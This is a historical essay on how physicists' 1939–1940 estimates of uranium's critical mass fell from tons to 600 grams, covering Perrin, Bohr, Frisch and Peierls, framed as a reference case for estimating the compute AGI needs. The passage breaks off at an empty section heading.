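# Critical mass estimates for a uranium bomb, and what their revision implies for estimates of AGI's compute requirement

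## What is a critical mass, and why did it decide whether a bomb was possible?

The critical mass of a material is the smallest amount of it, in a given form and surroundings, that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Between 1939 and 1941, physicists in several countries tried to calculate it for uranium, because it largely determined whether anyone could build an atomic bomb. Their answers ranged from tens of tons down to about 600 grams, partly because of errors and partly because they were calculating the critical mass of different things. Physicists now estimate that a sphere of pure uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs, has a critical mass of about 46 kilograms.

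The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord treats the bomb as a reference case for later technologies, including artificial intelligence. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), he points out that scientists knew from the start how much the bomb would matter but were extremely uncertain whether it would be practical. Researchers who estimate how much computation artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches capable humans at nearly all cognitive work) will need face a similar task, because they are also estimating the resources a technology requires before it works. How far the comparison holds depends on what exactly went wrong with the uranium estimates, which takes some physics to explain.

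### Fission and the chain reaction

In December 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium that they had bombarded with neutrons, the uncharged particles in atomic nuclei. This was baffling because barium is not much more than half as heavy as uranium. Within weeks, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that a uranium nucleus can split into two large pieces when it absorbs a neutron, releasing a great deal of energy. Their two reports in *Nature* were the first to call this "fission", according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation.

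A single fission releases far too little energy to be useful. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's official 1945 account of the bomb project, the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth compared nuclear reactions with fire. A match heats the fuel next to it, which burns and heats more fuel. Smyth notes that the nuclear reactions of the 1930s did not spread in this way, and that the experiments always used far more energy than they produced. Fission can spread because neutrons cause it and its fragments emit more of them. Each fission of uranium-235 releases two or three neutrons. If two of these split further nuclei, one fission leads to two, then four, then eight, and after a little over eighty doublings the number exceeds the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium.

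In London in 1933, five years before fission was discovered, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard reasoned that an element which gave off two neutrons for every one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction in a "sufficiently large mass". He did not know of any such element. On his blog Nuclear Secrecy, the historian Alex Wellerstein finds that most of Szilard's 1934 patent describes a device that would not have worked, and he thinks contemporaries had fair reason to dismiss it. Still, Szilard had already seen that the reaction would need a minimum amount of material.

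### Why a small lump does nothing

*Statement Of The Problem*, the second chapter of Smyth's report, which is online at the Nuclear Weapon Archive, lists four things that can happen to a neutron in a lump of uranium: it escapes, a uranium nucleus absorbs it without splitting, an impurity absorbs it, or it causes a fission. The chain reaction continues only if the neutrons gained from fission make up for those lost in the other three ways. Each fission of uranium-235 releases about 2.6 neutrons, and one of them has to cause the next fission. The reaction can therefore lose the other 1.6, or about 60%, but it dies out if it loses more.

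The size of a lump of uranium matters because fission produces neutrons throughout its volume, while neutrons escape through its surface. A sphere's surface grows with the square of its radius and its volume with the cube, so a larger sphere loses a smaller share of its neutrons. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, defined the critical radius as the radius at which the surplus of neutrons from fission equals the loss through the surface. The critical mass is the mass of a sphere with that radius.

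This makes the critical mass a threshold. In a lump below it, each generation of neutrons is smaller than the one before, and a stray neutron sets off at most a short run of fissions. Nine-tenths of a critical mass is therefore not enough for even a small bomb. The number mattered so much in 1939 because it set the minimum amount of material a country would have to produce to make a bomb.

To calculate the threshold, physicists need to know how readily neutrons hit nuclei. They express this as a cross section, which is a probability written as an area. Smyth's picture is of bullets flying at a thin sheet studded with steel discs: the larger the discs, the likelier a hit. A nucleus is roughly 10⁻¹² centimetres across, so the natural unit is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres, which physicists call a barn. The discs are only a manner of speaking, though. The same nucleus has one cross section for fission,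 another for scattering (the neutron bounces off) and a third for capture (the nucleus keeps the neutron without splitting), and all of them change with the neutron's speed, as the Department of Energy's *Cross Section* explains. For uranium-235 and neutrons at about the speed at which fission releases them, the best modern value of the fission cross section is 1.2 barns, according to Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*. (This is Mark Chadwick of Los Alamos. James Chadwick, who discovered the neutron, comes into the story later.)

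The cross section determines the mean free path, the average distance a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus. If a cubic centimetre holds *n* nuclei and each has cross section *σ*, the mean free path is 1/(*nσ*), so a larger cross section means a shorter path. In a lump much smaller than the mean free path, most neutrons escape without hitting a nucleus, so a critical lump must be comparable in size to the path. Frisch and Peierls stated that, for a material of given composition, the critical radius is proportional to the mean free path.

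Much of the later trouble with the estimates comes from the fact that mass grows with the cube of the radius. If all the cross sections are half what a physicist assumed, the mean free path doubles, the critical radius doubles with it, and the critical mass increases eightfold. Ordinary measurement errors can therefore produce very large errors in the estimated critical mass.

In *Rudolf Peierls' 1939 Analysis of Critical Conditions in Neutron Multiplication*, the physicist Cameron Reed calculates the critical mass with modern data. He uses a fission cross section of 1.235 barns, a scattering cross section of 4.566 barns and 2.637 neutrons per fission, and gets a critical radius of about 8.3 centimetres and a mass of about 45 kilograms. With these values, a neutron travels three to four centimetres between collisions, and roughly four collisions in five only deflect it. Its zigzag path through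 the metal gives it more chances to cause a fission before it reaches the surface.

Reed's later article, *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (2025), gives the modern value as about 46 kilograms, and Chadwick gives the same number for a sphere of pure uranium-235. The one-kilogram difference from the worked calculation doesn't matter here. This report compares every estimate that follows with 46 kilograms, the value for a bare sphere of the pure isotope.

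### Why uranium has no single critical mass

The reference critical mass is for a bare metal sphere of pure uranium-235 in which the neutrons are fast. Changing any of these conditions changes the critical mass, and some materials have no critical mass.

The isotope makes the largest difference. Isotopes are forms of an element whose nuclei differ in weight but which behave alike chemically. Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235. Neutrons of any speed can split uranium-235. Uranium-238 splits only when hit by a neutron with energy above roughly one million electron volts, and seldom even then if the energy is just above that threshold. Chadwick gives its fission cross section as 0.014 barns at one million electron volts and 0.538 barns at two million. Fission releases many neutrons with more than enough energy, but collisions with uranium-238 soon slow them below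 the threshold, and at certain intermediate speeds uranium-238 is very likely to capture them. These losses happen throughout the volume, just as fission does, so adding more metal does not reduce their share. A block of natural uranium metal on its own will not sustain a chain reaction at any size.

There are two ways around this. The first is to slow the neutrons down. Uranium-235 splits much more readily when neutrons are slow, and the 0.7% in natural uranium can then be enough, provided the neutrons are away from uranium-238 while they pass through intermediate speeds. Physicists arrange this by placing the uranium among a light material such as graphite, called a moderator, in which neutrons lose their energy through repeated collisions. Smyth's second chapter records that in the summer of 1940 physicists were almost certain that such an arrangement would take tons of uranium and tons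 of moderator. Nuclear reactors work this way, but a bomb can't, because slow neutrons take too long from one fission to the next. As Ord explains, the heat of the reaction would drive the uranium apart when very little of it had split.

The second way is to remove the uranium-238. Fast neutrons, which still move about as quickly as when fission released them, then have little to hit except uranium-235. A fast neutron is less likely than a slow one to cause fission each time it meets a uranium-235 nucleus, but almost nothing is left to capture it, and the reaction runs quickly enough to explode. Only this method has a critical mass measured in kilograms.

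Critical mass also depends on the uranium's chemical form and surroundings. In uranium oxide, oxygen atoms take up room between the uranium atoms, so a neutron travels farther before it hits a uranium atom, and the critical mass is larger than for the metal. A layer of other material around the uranium reduces the critical mass by sending some of the escaping neutrons back. The French physicist Francis Perrin published the first estimate in May 1939, about 40 metric tons, or 12 with a surrounding layer. Reed makes clear in *Francis Perrin's 1939 Analysis of Uranium Criticality* that these figures were for uranium oxide with the isotopes in their natural proportions. A good part of the later fall from tons to grams was therefore a change of material rather than a correction to a single quantity. Ord's history obscures this by presenting Perrin's figures as estimates for pure uranium-235.

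The term "critical mass" seems to come from Perrin's paper of 1 May 1939, which used it, in French, for a substance from which nobody could have made a bomb. In *Origin of 'Critical Mass'*, Reed (2004) reported finding no earlier printed use and asked readers for one. The columnist William Safire had dated the term to 1940 and credited it to the historian Margaret Gowing, who was then an undergraduate studying economic history. The *Oxford English Dictionary* traced it, through Gowing, to Frisch and Peierls, but they wrote of a critical size, a critical amount and a critical radius.

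### Mass multiplied by the cost of separation

A bomb needed uranium-235 with most of the uranium-238 removed, so according to Ord, its cost was roughly the critical mass multiplied by the cost of separating each kilogram. The formula is only approximate, because a separation plant costs a great deal before it produces anything and a working bomb needs more than the bare minimum of material. It also leaves out plutonium, which reactors make from uranium-238 and chemists can extract by ordinary means, but nobody had isolated plutonium until 1941. For a uranium bomb, the formula does cover the main expense, since by Ord's figures isotope separation took about 60% of the Manhattan Project budget.

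In 1939 nobody knew either factor, though the theory needed to calculate the mass arrived early. Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist at the University of Birmingham, submitted a paper with formulas for the critical radius in June of that year. Reed explains that he put no numbers into them because he had no reliable values for the cross sections or for the neutrons released per fission. Smyth's second chapter says that a year later physicists could calculate the critical size in principle, but the constants were so uncertain that their estimates differed widely. People commonly spoke of one to a hundred kilograms of uranium-235, and many suspected that the true figure might be too large for any practical purpose.

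They knew even less about separation. The two isotopes are chemically identical, so any method had to exploit the difference in their weights, which is a little over 1%. According to a Department of Energy history of the project, no proven method existed for separating them in any quantity. Hydrogen was the only element whose isotopes anyone had separated on a large scale, and it was easier because one of its isotopes weighs twice as much as the other. Only about one uranium atom in 140 is uranium-235, so each kilogram of it would take at least 140 kilograms of natural uranium. Raw material was therefore also a worry, because by 1940 the United States had produced no more than a few grams of uranium metal.

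The cost of a bomb's uranium depended on the critical mass multiplied by the cost per kilogram, so the uncertainties in the two multiplied as well. In 1940 physicists were quoting critical masses from one to a hundred kilograms. If, for illustration, the cost per kilogram was also uncertain by a factor of a hundred, the total cost was uncertain by a factor of ten thousand, and the project might be within reach of a large company or beyond the means of any government. Physicists could narrow the range for the critical mass by measuring the cross sections more accurately with a particle accelerator in a university laboratory. The cost per kilogram of uranium-235 was a matter of industrial engineering, and a smaller critical mass did not reduce it.

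## Why did the estimates of 1939 run to tons, or to a whole nation's industry?

By the summer of 1939 physicists had two reasons to think that a uranium bomb was out of reach. In Paris, Francis Perrin had calculated a critical mass of about 40 metric tons. In Princeton, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had argued that a bomb would take the efforts of an entire country. These arguments had very little to do with each other. Perrin's figure was for ordinary uranium oxide, which needs no isotope separation. Bohr thought the national effort would be needed to separate the isotopes, and his argument contained no figure for the mass.

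### Perrin's 40 tons

Perrin worked with the Paris group of Frédéric Joliot-Curie, Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski. Nesvizhevsky and Villain describe the group's experiments in *The discovery of the neutron and its consequences (1930–1940)*. The physicists put a neutron source at the centre of a copper sphere, lowered the sphere into a bath of water, and compared neutron counts with the sphere holding uranium oxide, water or a mixture of the two. With uranium inside, they found many more neutrons than the source could account for. They estimated that each fission released 3.5 neutrons, give or take 0.7. The modern value for fission caused by slow neutrons, as in their apparatus, is about 2.4.

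That estimate appeared in *Nature* on 22 April 1939, and Perrin's paper followed nine days later. The sphere in the laboratory was too small to keep a reaction going without its source, so the natural next step was to work out how large a sphere would have to be to do so.

In the calculation, neutrons diffuse through the oxide much as a gas spreads through a room, while fission adds to their number and some leak out at the surface. If *D* measures how quickly they spread, and *κ* is the net number of neutrons that each neutron adds per second (fission gains minus capture losses), then the population in a bare sphere holds steady at a radius of *R* = π√(*D*/*κ*). A surrounding layer allows a smaller radius, which is how Perrin's estimate fell from 40 tons to 12. Reed compares Perrin's treatment with the one Robert Serber taught to new arrivals at Los Alamos in 1943, which also used diffusion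 theory.

The formula gives a radius only if *κ* is positive. If capture removes more neutrons than fission adds, no amount of material is critical. In May 1939 Perrin could not know which case applied to natural uranium, because the cross sections were so poorly measured. Reed gives only the "likely provenance" of the values Perrin used, so their origin is partly inferred. The neutron count from Perrin's own laboratory is an obvious candidate for one of them, and it would have made a chain reaction look more feasible. A chain reaction can lose 2.5 neutrons per fission if each fission releases 3.5, but only 1.4 if each releases 2.4.

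Perrin's figure was too low for the material he described, because natural uranium on its own has no critical mass, and the oxygen in the oxide does not help. Nesvizhevsky and Villain's claim that the Paris assembly would have exploded at some finite size would hold only if *κ* had been positive.

It is less clear whether Perrin had fast or slow neutrons in mind. In his 2004 note on the term "critical mass", Reed placed the 40 tons in a discussion of moderated, or slowed, neutrons, but in his later talk on Perrin he called it the first numerical estimate of a fast-neutron critical mass for a uranium compound. The figure is wrong for fast neutrons, but it is about right as a rough estimate of the natural uranium needed for a slow-neutron reactor, although Perrin would have had to add a good moderator. For comparison, an American government committee that met that October to plan experiments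 with uranium and graphite was considering fifty tons of uranium oxide.

Forty tons was not a discouraging estimate if the aim was a power station. The French group cared far more about power than about bombs, according to *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a detailed history of how people reacted to the discovery in 1939. But in early May Joliot-Curie, Halban and Kowarski filed patents on both power and bombs, one of them covering a nuclear explosion.

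Ord mistakes Perrin's figures for estimates for pure uranium-235. He gives them as 44 tons for a bare sphere and 13 tons with a neutron reflector, which are Perrin's 40 and 12 metric tons converted into American short tons. This reading would mean that the estimate for a single substance fell by a factor of about 67,000 in ten months. Ord also says that Frisch and Peierls were the first to consider fast fission in nearly pure uranium-235, which is correct but hard to reconcile with his reading of Perrin.

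Uranium oxide of the kind Perrin considered is about 85% uranium by weight, and 0.7% of that uranium is uranium-235. His 40 tons would therefore have contained roughly 240 kilograms of uranium-235, about five times the critical mass of pure uranium-235 metal. This uranium-235 was useless because uranium-238 surrounded it.

### Why Bohr thought separation was the obstacle

Bohr had worked out the role of the two isotopes three months before Perrin's paper. According to an article in the journal Inference, the Czech physicist George Placzek told Bohr on 5 February 1939 that his picture of fission made no sense.

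Placzek's objection concerned neutrons with an energy of about 25 electron volts. Uranium captures these much more readily than slightly faster or slower neutrons, an effect called a resonance. Bohr held that a neutron first merges with a nucleus to form an agitated new nucleus, which may then either settle down and keep the neutron or split. If so, whatever makes merging more likely at 25 electron volts should also make fission more likely. But experimenters had seen no peak in fission at that energy.

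Bohr left the table agitated and, shortly after reaching his office, realized that the two effects came from different isotopes. Uranium-238 was capturing the neutrons at the resonance, and uranium-235 was splitting.

The reason is that nuclei with even numbers of both protons and neutrons are more tightly bound than those with an odd number of neutrons. When uranium-235 absorbs a neutron, it becomes uranium-236, which has even numbers of both, and the extra binding releases enough energy to stretch the nucleus until it breaks. Uranium-238 becomes uranium-239, which has an odd number of neutrons. This absorption releases less energy, and a slow neutron has almost no kinetic energy to make up the difference.

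Bohr set this out in a letter to the *Physical Review* dated 7 February. His argument was theoretical, without equations, and Placzek bet against it with the Princeton physicist John Wheeler. Wheeler staked $18.36 to Placzek's one cent, matching the approximate ratio of a proton's mass to an electron's. By 1940 Alfred Nier at the University of Minnesota had separated enough of the two isotopes for a direct test. The test supported Bohr, and Placzek sent Wheeler a money order for one cent.

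Bohr's letter did not mention weapons, but he understood what it implied about them. Slow neutrons could split only the rare isotope, so anyone who wanted an explosion would have to separate it from the rest of the uranium. Bohr concluded that nobody could produce a bomb in practice and, according to the *Inference* article, was relieved.

The physics was right, but Bohr's conclusion about industry also depended on how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. He assumed that the amount was large, though nobody had calculated it.

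His argument was still influential. Rudolf Peierls hesitated that summer to publish his formula for the critical radius because he did not want to draw attention to such a delicate subject. Badash and colleagues report that he published it once he was convinced that ordinary uranium would hardly sustain a chain reaction, and that a bomb would need tangible amounts of separated uranium-235, which he thought improbable.

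### What Bohr said, and who remembered it

Ord quotes the best-known form of Bohr's remark, that a bomb could "never be done" without turning the United States into "one huge factory". He dates the remark to 1939 but cites no source for it. His footnote supports only the joke Bohr made years later, when he saw the American plants, that he had been right.

A milder version is better sourced, though it depends on John Wheeler alone. Wheeler, who worked with Bohr on the theory of fission that spring, told the story several times. In *Fission Then and Now* (1962), he recalled Bohr saying "at the time" that the scale of the enterprise was too fantastic to imagine and would demand the efforts of an entire nation. He gave no date beyond the spring of 1939. Historians usually quote the wording in his later article, *Mechanism of fission* (1967): "It would take the entire efforts of a country to make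 a bomb." Badash and colleagues, who quote that article, place the conversation on 16 April and note that Wheeler elsewhere gave 16 March.

In *Bohr in America*, recorded in December 1996, Wheeler settled on 16 March as the date of the conversation, exactly two months after Bohr's arrival. He placed it in an office that had been Einstein's and by then belonged to Eugene Wigner, with Edward Teller also present. He could not remember whether Leo Szilard was there. Badash and colleagues list Placzek and Bohr's assistant Léon Rosenfeld instead of Teller, but allow that others may have been present.

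March is perhaps likelier, because Wheeler tied that date to another event and 16 April was a Sunday. But his memory for dates was imperfect: the 1962 article has Bohr landing in New York on "Sunday, 16 January 1939", which was a Monday. The accounts from 1962 to 1996 agree on the substance, that a bomb was possible in principle and would take a nation to make. But they date from 23 to 57 years after the event and all rely on one person's memory, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

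Bohr's own recollection is more cautious. In a draft letter to the German physicist Werner Heisenberg, written in or after 1957 and never sent, he recalled telling a public audience in Birmingham in June 1939 about the effects of a bomb made from separated uranium, and adding that the technical preparations would be so large that nobody knew how soon they could be overcome. This too is a late memory, and Bohr had a reason to stress how much he had understood, because he was disputing Heisenberg's account of their 1941 meeting in occupied Copenhagen. But neither his account nor Wheeler's supports the word "never" in the factory version.

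Newspapers from the time support part of this, though the comparison with a nation's efforts comes from Wheeler. At the end of April 1939 the American Physical Society met in Washington, and reporters wrote that Bohr insisted a chain reaction in pure uranium-235 could in theory destroy everything for miles around a laboratory. They also mentioned a separation method proposed by Lars Onsager of Yale, which might yield enough of the isotope to wreck New York if it worked well. Separation was therefore already central to the public discussion.

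Bohr's estimate has held up much better than Perrin's. He had identified the expensive step, and he was right that it called for industry on a national scale, but he wrongly took that as a reason why nobody would do it. Robert Oppenheimer recalled, in a lecture on Bohr published in The New York Review of Books, that when Bohr went home to Denmark in 1939 he did not expect an explosive use of fission soon.

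### Bombs too heavy to fly

The other well-known picture from 1939, of a bomb in a ship, comes from the letter Albert Einstein signed on 2 August to warn President Roosevelt about uranium. A single bomb, carried by boat and exploded in a port, might destroy the port and some of the land around it, but such bombs "might very well prove to be too heavy for transportation by air".

Szilard, who drafted the letter, had held this view since the spring. On 31 March, a month before Perrin published, he wrote to the physicist Victor Weisskopf that a fast-neutron bomb would very likely be too heavy for an aeroplane, though boats could probably carry it easily. Szilard therefore did not get the idea from Perrin.

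The letter to Roosevelt described a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium, but gave no weight and did not mention isotopes. It suggested that a ship might carry the bomb, which fits the tens of tons that physicists associated with natural uranium. Szilard was spending that summer planning a large experiment with natural uranium and carbon. The committee that Roosevelt set up took the same approach, and recommended buying four tons of graphite and then, if the first results were good, the fifty tons of uranium oxide. That order made sense for a reactor, but a reactor of this kind would not have worked as a bomb.

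The letter's forecast about weight was wrong, since an aircraft carried the bomb in 1945, but it was hedged and did not discourage anyone. Szilard wanted official attention for a weapon that he thought would be clumsy but still devastating, and worth sending by ship against a port. The difference between one ton and forty hardly mattered for that purpose, but it would have mattered a great deal to a government deciding whether to build separation plants.

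The German physicist Flügge (1939) was even more optimistic in *Kann der Energieinhalt der Atomkerne technisch nutzbar gemacht werden?* (roughly, "Can the energy of atomic nuclei be put to technical use?"). His review of the world's fission research appeared in June and alarmed physicists in Britain, France and the United States because it came from the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Chemistry in Berlin, where Hahn and Strassmann had discovered fission. Flügge calculated that a mass of uranium above the critical size would all be transformed in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, in an "exceedingly violent explosion".

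Flügge's estimate assumed that all the uranium could take part in the reaction, but according to Bohr's argument, slow neutrons could split less than 1% of it. The explosion Flügge described would not have happened in natural uranium. His estimate failed for much the same reason as Perrin's. It treated uranium as one substance, which in his case led to too much confidence in a bomb.

### How much pure uranium-235?

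By the end of April 1939, anyone who accepted Bohr's reasoning could see that the useful question was how much of the separated isotope a bomb would need. A few physicists suggested sizes, but these were guesses or illustrations.

Not all physicists in 1939 thought a bomb would need tons of uranium. Oppenheimer gave the smallest estimate, one litre of material. In a letter dated 5 February, he wrote that a ten-centimetre cube of uranium deuteride, a compound of uranium with heavy hydrogen, "might very well blow itself to hell". He wrote this before Bohr had worked out the isotopes' different roles in fission, and the guess was far too optimistic for natural uranium.

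Wendell Furry of Harvard came closest to the right question. At the Washington meeting he agreed that a mass of uranium-235 a yard across would "tear a very large hole in the landscape", though he thought it very unlikely that anyone would ever have one. A solid metal sphere of that diameter would weigh about seven and a half tons, some 160 times the modern critical mass of 46 kilograms that Chadwick gives.

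Furry's remark may be the closest thing in 1939 to the estimate of tons of the pure isotope that Ord attributes to Perrin. But Furry was naming an amount that would certainly be enough, to reassure people that they would never see it, rather than calculating the critical mass. If he had asked for the smallest amount that would explode, the answer would have been a sphere about 17 centimetres across.

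## How did Frisch and Peierls get from tons to 600 grams?

Ten months after Wendell Furry imagined a yard-wide mass of uranium-235, Frisch and Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated how much of it an explosion would need. The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940), their secret paper for the British government, gives the critical size as "about one pound", or 600 grams in the technical part. Peierls had already published a formula for the critical size, and Frisch thought of applying it to the pure isotope. They had made no new measurements on uranium.

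### Peierls's formula

Peierls took up the problem because he suspected that the sharp threshold in Francis Perrin's theory came from rough mathematics, as he told the historian Martin Sherwin in June 1979 (*Sir Rudolf Peierls's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History). He worked out a better theory and found that the threshold was just as sharp. He later thought he could have seen this right away.

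The *Proceedings of the Cambridge Philosophical Society* received his paper on 14 June 1939 and published it in October. As Reed explains, the critical radius in Peierls's theory depends on how closely the nuclei are packed and on three properties of each nucleus: its fission cross section (*F*), its scattering cross section (*S*) and the number of neutrons it releases when it splits (*ν*). Peierls combined these three into a single number, *ξ*:

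*ξ*² = (*ν* − 1)*F* / (*S* + *νF*)

The bottom of the fraction is all the neutrons that come out of collisions, whether they bounced off a nucleus or came from a fission. The top is the neutrons left over after each fission has replaced the neutron that caused it. The lump has to be large if *ξ* is close to 0, because collisions add hardly any neutrons, and can be small if *ξ* is close to 1, because almost every neutron that comes out is a new one.

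Peierls could not solve the problem exactly for every value of *ξ*, so he found approximate formulas for the two ends of the range. With modern values for uranium-235, Reed gets *ξ* = 0.51, almost exactly in the middle, where neither formula strictly applies. The average of the two still gives a critical radius only 4.6% larger, and a mass about 14% larger, than the diffusion theory that physicists later used at Los Alamos. So in 1939 Peierls had a good enough method to estimate the critical mass of a bomb, but he did not have the input values he needed to use it.

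Historians differ over whether Peierls already had a uranium-235 bomb in mind. Chadwick writes that Peierls had realized in 1939 that a fast chain reaction was possible in that isotope. Reed thinks that Peierls apparently did not consider such a bomb until Frisch raised it. Peierls's own account supports Reed. He told Sherwin that Frisch settled his doubts about publishing. Frisch explained that Bohr and Wheeler's analysis of fission, published on 1 September, ruled out a fast chain reaction as a practical matter. Peierls added a note to the proofs of his paper saying that their work supported his arguments. If he had been thinking of a bomb made from the pure isotope, he would hardly have published the formula for its size in an open journal a month after war broke out with Germany.

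### Frisch's question

Otto Frisch, who had explained fission with Lise Meitner, came to Birmingham in the summer of 1939. The British authorities classed both him and Peierls as enemy aliens, which kept them away from radar, the most secret work in the department. According to Chadwick, officials thought nuclear physics was less sensitive and let them continue with it.

Frisch, too, had been sceptical about a bomb. When the British Chemical Society asked him to review recent nuclear physics, he relied on Bohr and wrote that uranium could not produce a violent chain reaction. He found this conclusion comforting, but during the first winter of the war he began to wonder whether it was true.

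A chain reaction might run on fast or slow neutrons, in uranium-238 or uranium-235. Bohr's reasoning ruled out uranium-238 at either speed, and Frisch had already explained in his review why slow neutrons in uranium-235 could not produce much of an explosion. That left fast neutrons in uranium-235, which matter only if the uranium-238 is removed.

According to the University of Birmingham's *Rudolf Peierls* page, Frisch asked Peierls what would happen if someone gave him a quantity of pure uranium-235. Reed dates the question to around February 1940.

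Frisch and Peierls believed that nobody had seriously considered using nearly pure uranium-235 in a bomb. No one is known to have published a calculation of how much it would take, though the question seems obvious now and newspapers had come close to it the previous April.

One reason for this, Peierls told Sherwin, was that a lump of pure uranium-235 seemed like "science fiction" at the time. Physicists who separated isotopes were proud to obtain micrograms or milligrams, and uranium was no easier to separate than the elements they had worked with. He thought people did not ask what a pure isotope would do when obtaining one was so impractical, and did not ask what large-scale separation would cost until they had seen how powerful the effect would be.

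Nobody calculated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need, because separating it in quantity seemed hopeless, and separation seemed hopeless partly because everyone assumed that the amount was large. Frisch was better placed than most to question this, since he had been studying a new method of separating isotopes and had come to think that it could work for uranium, although a pure sample would still be difficult to obtain.

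### Why the neutrons had to be fast

Before making their own proposal, Frisch and Peierls explained why the approaches others had tried would not produce a bomb. Several groups had mixed uranium with water to slow the neutrons. Frisch and Peierls were fairly certain this would not work, and they argued that even if it did, it would make a poor bomb.

They argued that a neutron in such a mixture takes about a hundred-thousandth of a second to slow down, then travels for about a ten-thousandth of a second before it hits a uranium nucleus. The number of neutrons therefore needs at least a ten-thousandth of a second to grow by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7.

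Meanwhile the material heats up. At several thousand degrees its container bursts, and within another ten-thousandth of a second the uranium has spread out so far that the neutrons escape and the reaction stops. In that time the reaction grows by only about another factor of 2.7, so the total energy released is only a few times what was needed to break the container, or about what ordinary high explosive delivers. Frisch later compared the result to a pile of gunpowder blowing up and said it was not worth the trouble.

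A chain reaction carried by fast neutrons grows some 25,000 times as fast as the reaction in water. Fast neutrons travel at about a billion centimetres per second. In pure uranium-235, on the figures Frisch and Peierls used, a neutron covers 2.6 centimetres before it hits a nucleus, which takes 2.6 billionths of a second. If each fission then yields about two neutrons, the number of neutrons doubles in that time and grows by a factor of *e* in about 4 billionths of a second. The uranium still flies apart, much more violently because it is so much hotter, but Frisch and Peierls calculated that a considerable part of the energy would be released first.

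Fast neutrons made the reaction quick enough to explode, and they also reduced the critical mass. They needed no water or graphite, so the uranium could be solid metal with its nuclei packed as closely as possible. This shortened the mean free path and therefore the critical radius.

### From 10 barns to 600 grams

Frisch and Peierls gave their calculation of the critical mass in a few sentences. They assumed a fission cross section of 10⁻²³ square centimetres (10 barns) for fast neutrons in uranium-235, 2.3 neutrons per fission, no appreciable scattering, and a metal density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre.

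The density fixes the number of nuclei in each cubic centimetre. Since 235 grams of uranium-235 contain 6.02 × 10²³ atoms, 15 grams contain

15 × 6.02 × 10²³ / 235 ≈ 3.84 × 10²² nuclei.

The mean free path is then

1 / (3.84 × 10²² × 10⁻²³) ≈ 2.6 cm.

Frisch and Peierls stated that the critical radius is 0.8 times the mean free path, which makes it 0.8 × 2.6 ≈ 2.1 centimetres. The last step is the volume of a sphere multiplied by its density:

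4/3 × π × (2.1 cm)³ ≈ 38.8 cm³, and 38.8 cm³ × 15 g/cm³ ≈ 580 g.

They rounded this to 600 grams. The sphere would be 4.2 centimetres across, about the size of a golf ball. In the non-technical part they rounded again, to a pound (454 grams).

The memorandum explains every step except the factor of 0.8. Its origin puzzled later physicists, and Reed's *Comments on the Physics of the Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (2022) treats it as a separate problem. Peierls's formula suggests an answer. If there is no scattering, *S* is zero and the fission cross section cancels out of the expression for *ξ*, leaving *ξ*² = (*ν* − 1)/*ν*. With 2.3 neutrons per fission this is 1.3/2.3, so *ξ* is about 0.75. The ratio of the critical radius to the mean free path then depends only on the number of neutrons per fission. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) takes this approach, using Peierls's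 approximate solution, and gets 0.8 directly. No known working by Frisch or Peierls confirms that they did the same, but it is the shortest derivation of the number from the 1939 paper.

The estimate was too low because of its guessed inputs, not its mathematics. Chadwick put the same inputs into the better formula that the Manhattan Project used from 1943 and obtained 440 grams, even less than Frisch and Peierls's 600 grams.

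### What they knew and what they guessed

The inputs to the calculation were of very uneven quality.

| Input | Value in the memorandum | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrons released per fission | 2.3 | Measured, in two independent experiments |
| Isotope that slow neutrons split | Uranium-235 | Inferred from Bohr's theory |
| Result when a fast neutron hits uranium-235 | Almost always fission | Inferred from theory |
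| Scattering | None to speak of | Assumed |
| Fission cross section for fast neutrons | 10 barns | Guessed |
| Density of the metal | 15 g/cm³ | Assumed (uranium metal is nearer 19) |

Only the number of neutrons per fission came from experiment, and even that had been measured in 1939 for fissions caused by slow neutrons. Frisch and Peierls applied the result to fast neutrons, which proved safe because the modern value for those is about 2.6.

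Frisch and Peierls openly acknowledged that the behaviour of uranium-235 under fast neutrons, the largest gap in their argument, was "not known experimentally". They relied instead on "rather simple theoretical arguments", which they did not spell out. They probably reasoned from Bohr's picture of fission that if even a slow neutron gives uranium-235 enough energy to split, a nucleus that absorbs a fast one should split at least as readily. This does not establish that almost every collision ends in fission, because a neutron can also bounce off the nucleus or knock out another neutron. Peierls admitted to Sherwin that he and Frisch had taken Bohr and Wheeler too literally.

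Theory could suggest that most collisions would cause fission, but not how often collisions happen. For that, Frisch and Peierls needed a cross section, and accounts differ on where they got 10 barns. Reed says they derived it from scattering theory. Peierls remembered it as a guess for which the Bohr–Wheeler theory gave "a fairly clear lead". Chadwick thinks they were influenced by a measurement in Paris, where a physicist named Goldstein had found 10 to 11 barns for fast neutrons in natural uranium. This was the total cross section, which covers every kind of collision, and most of those collisions were not fissions.

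These accounts fit together quite well. If nearly every collision with uranium-235 causes fission, the fission cross section nearly equals the total cross section, and a total measured in ordinary uranium could stand in for it. On this reading, one theoretical assumption let Frisch and Peierls both ignore scattering and treat a figure that was largely scattering as if it were all fission. This is a reconstruction, since they cited no source for the number.

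Physicists still disagree about how reasonable the guess was. Pearson (2024), in *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass*, calls it a conjecture that proved far too high but was not unreasonable at the time. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* is much harsher, describing both cross-section assumptions as physically wrong and the one for fission as an invention twenty times larger than the known value. The two judgements are compatible, because Frisch and Peierls seem not to have known of the published measurement that implied the smaller value. Given what they had read, 10 barns followed sensibly enough from their theory, though a more thorough search of the literature would have given them reason to doubt it.

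### How sure they were

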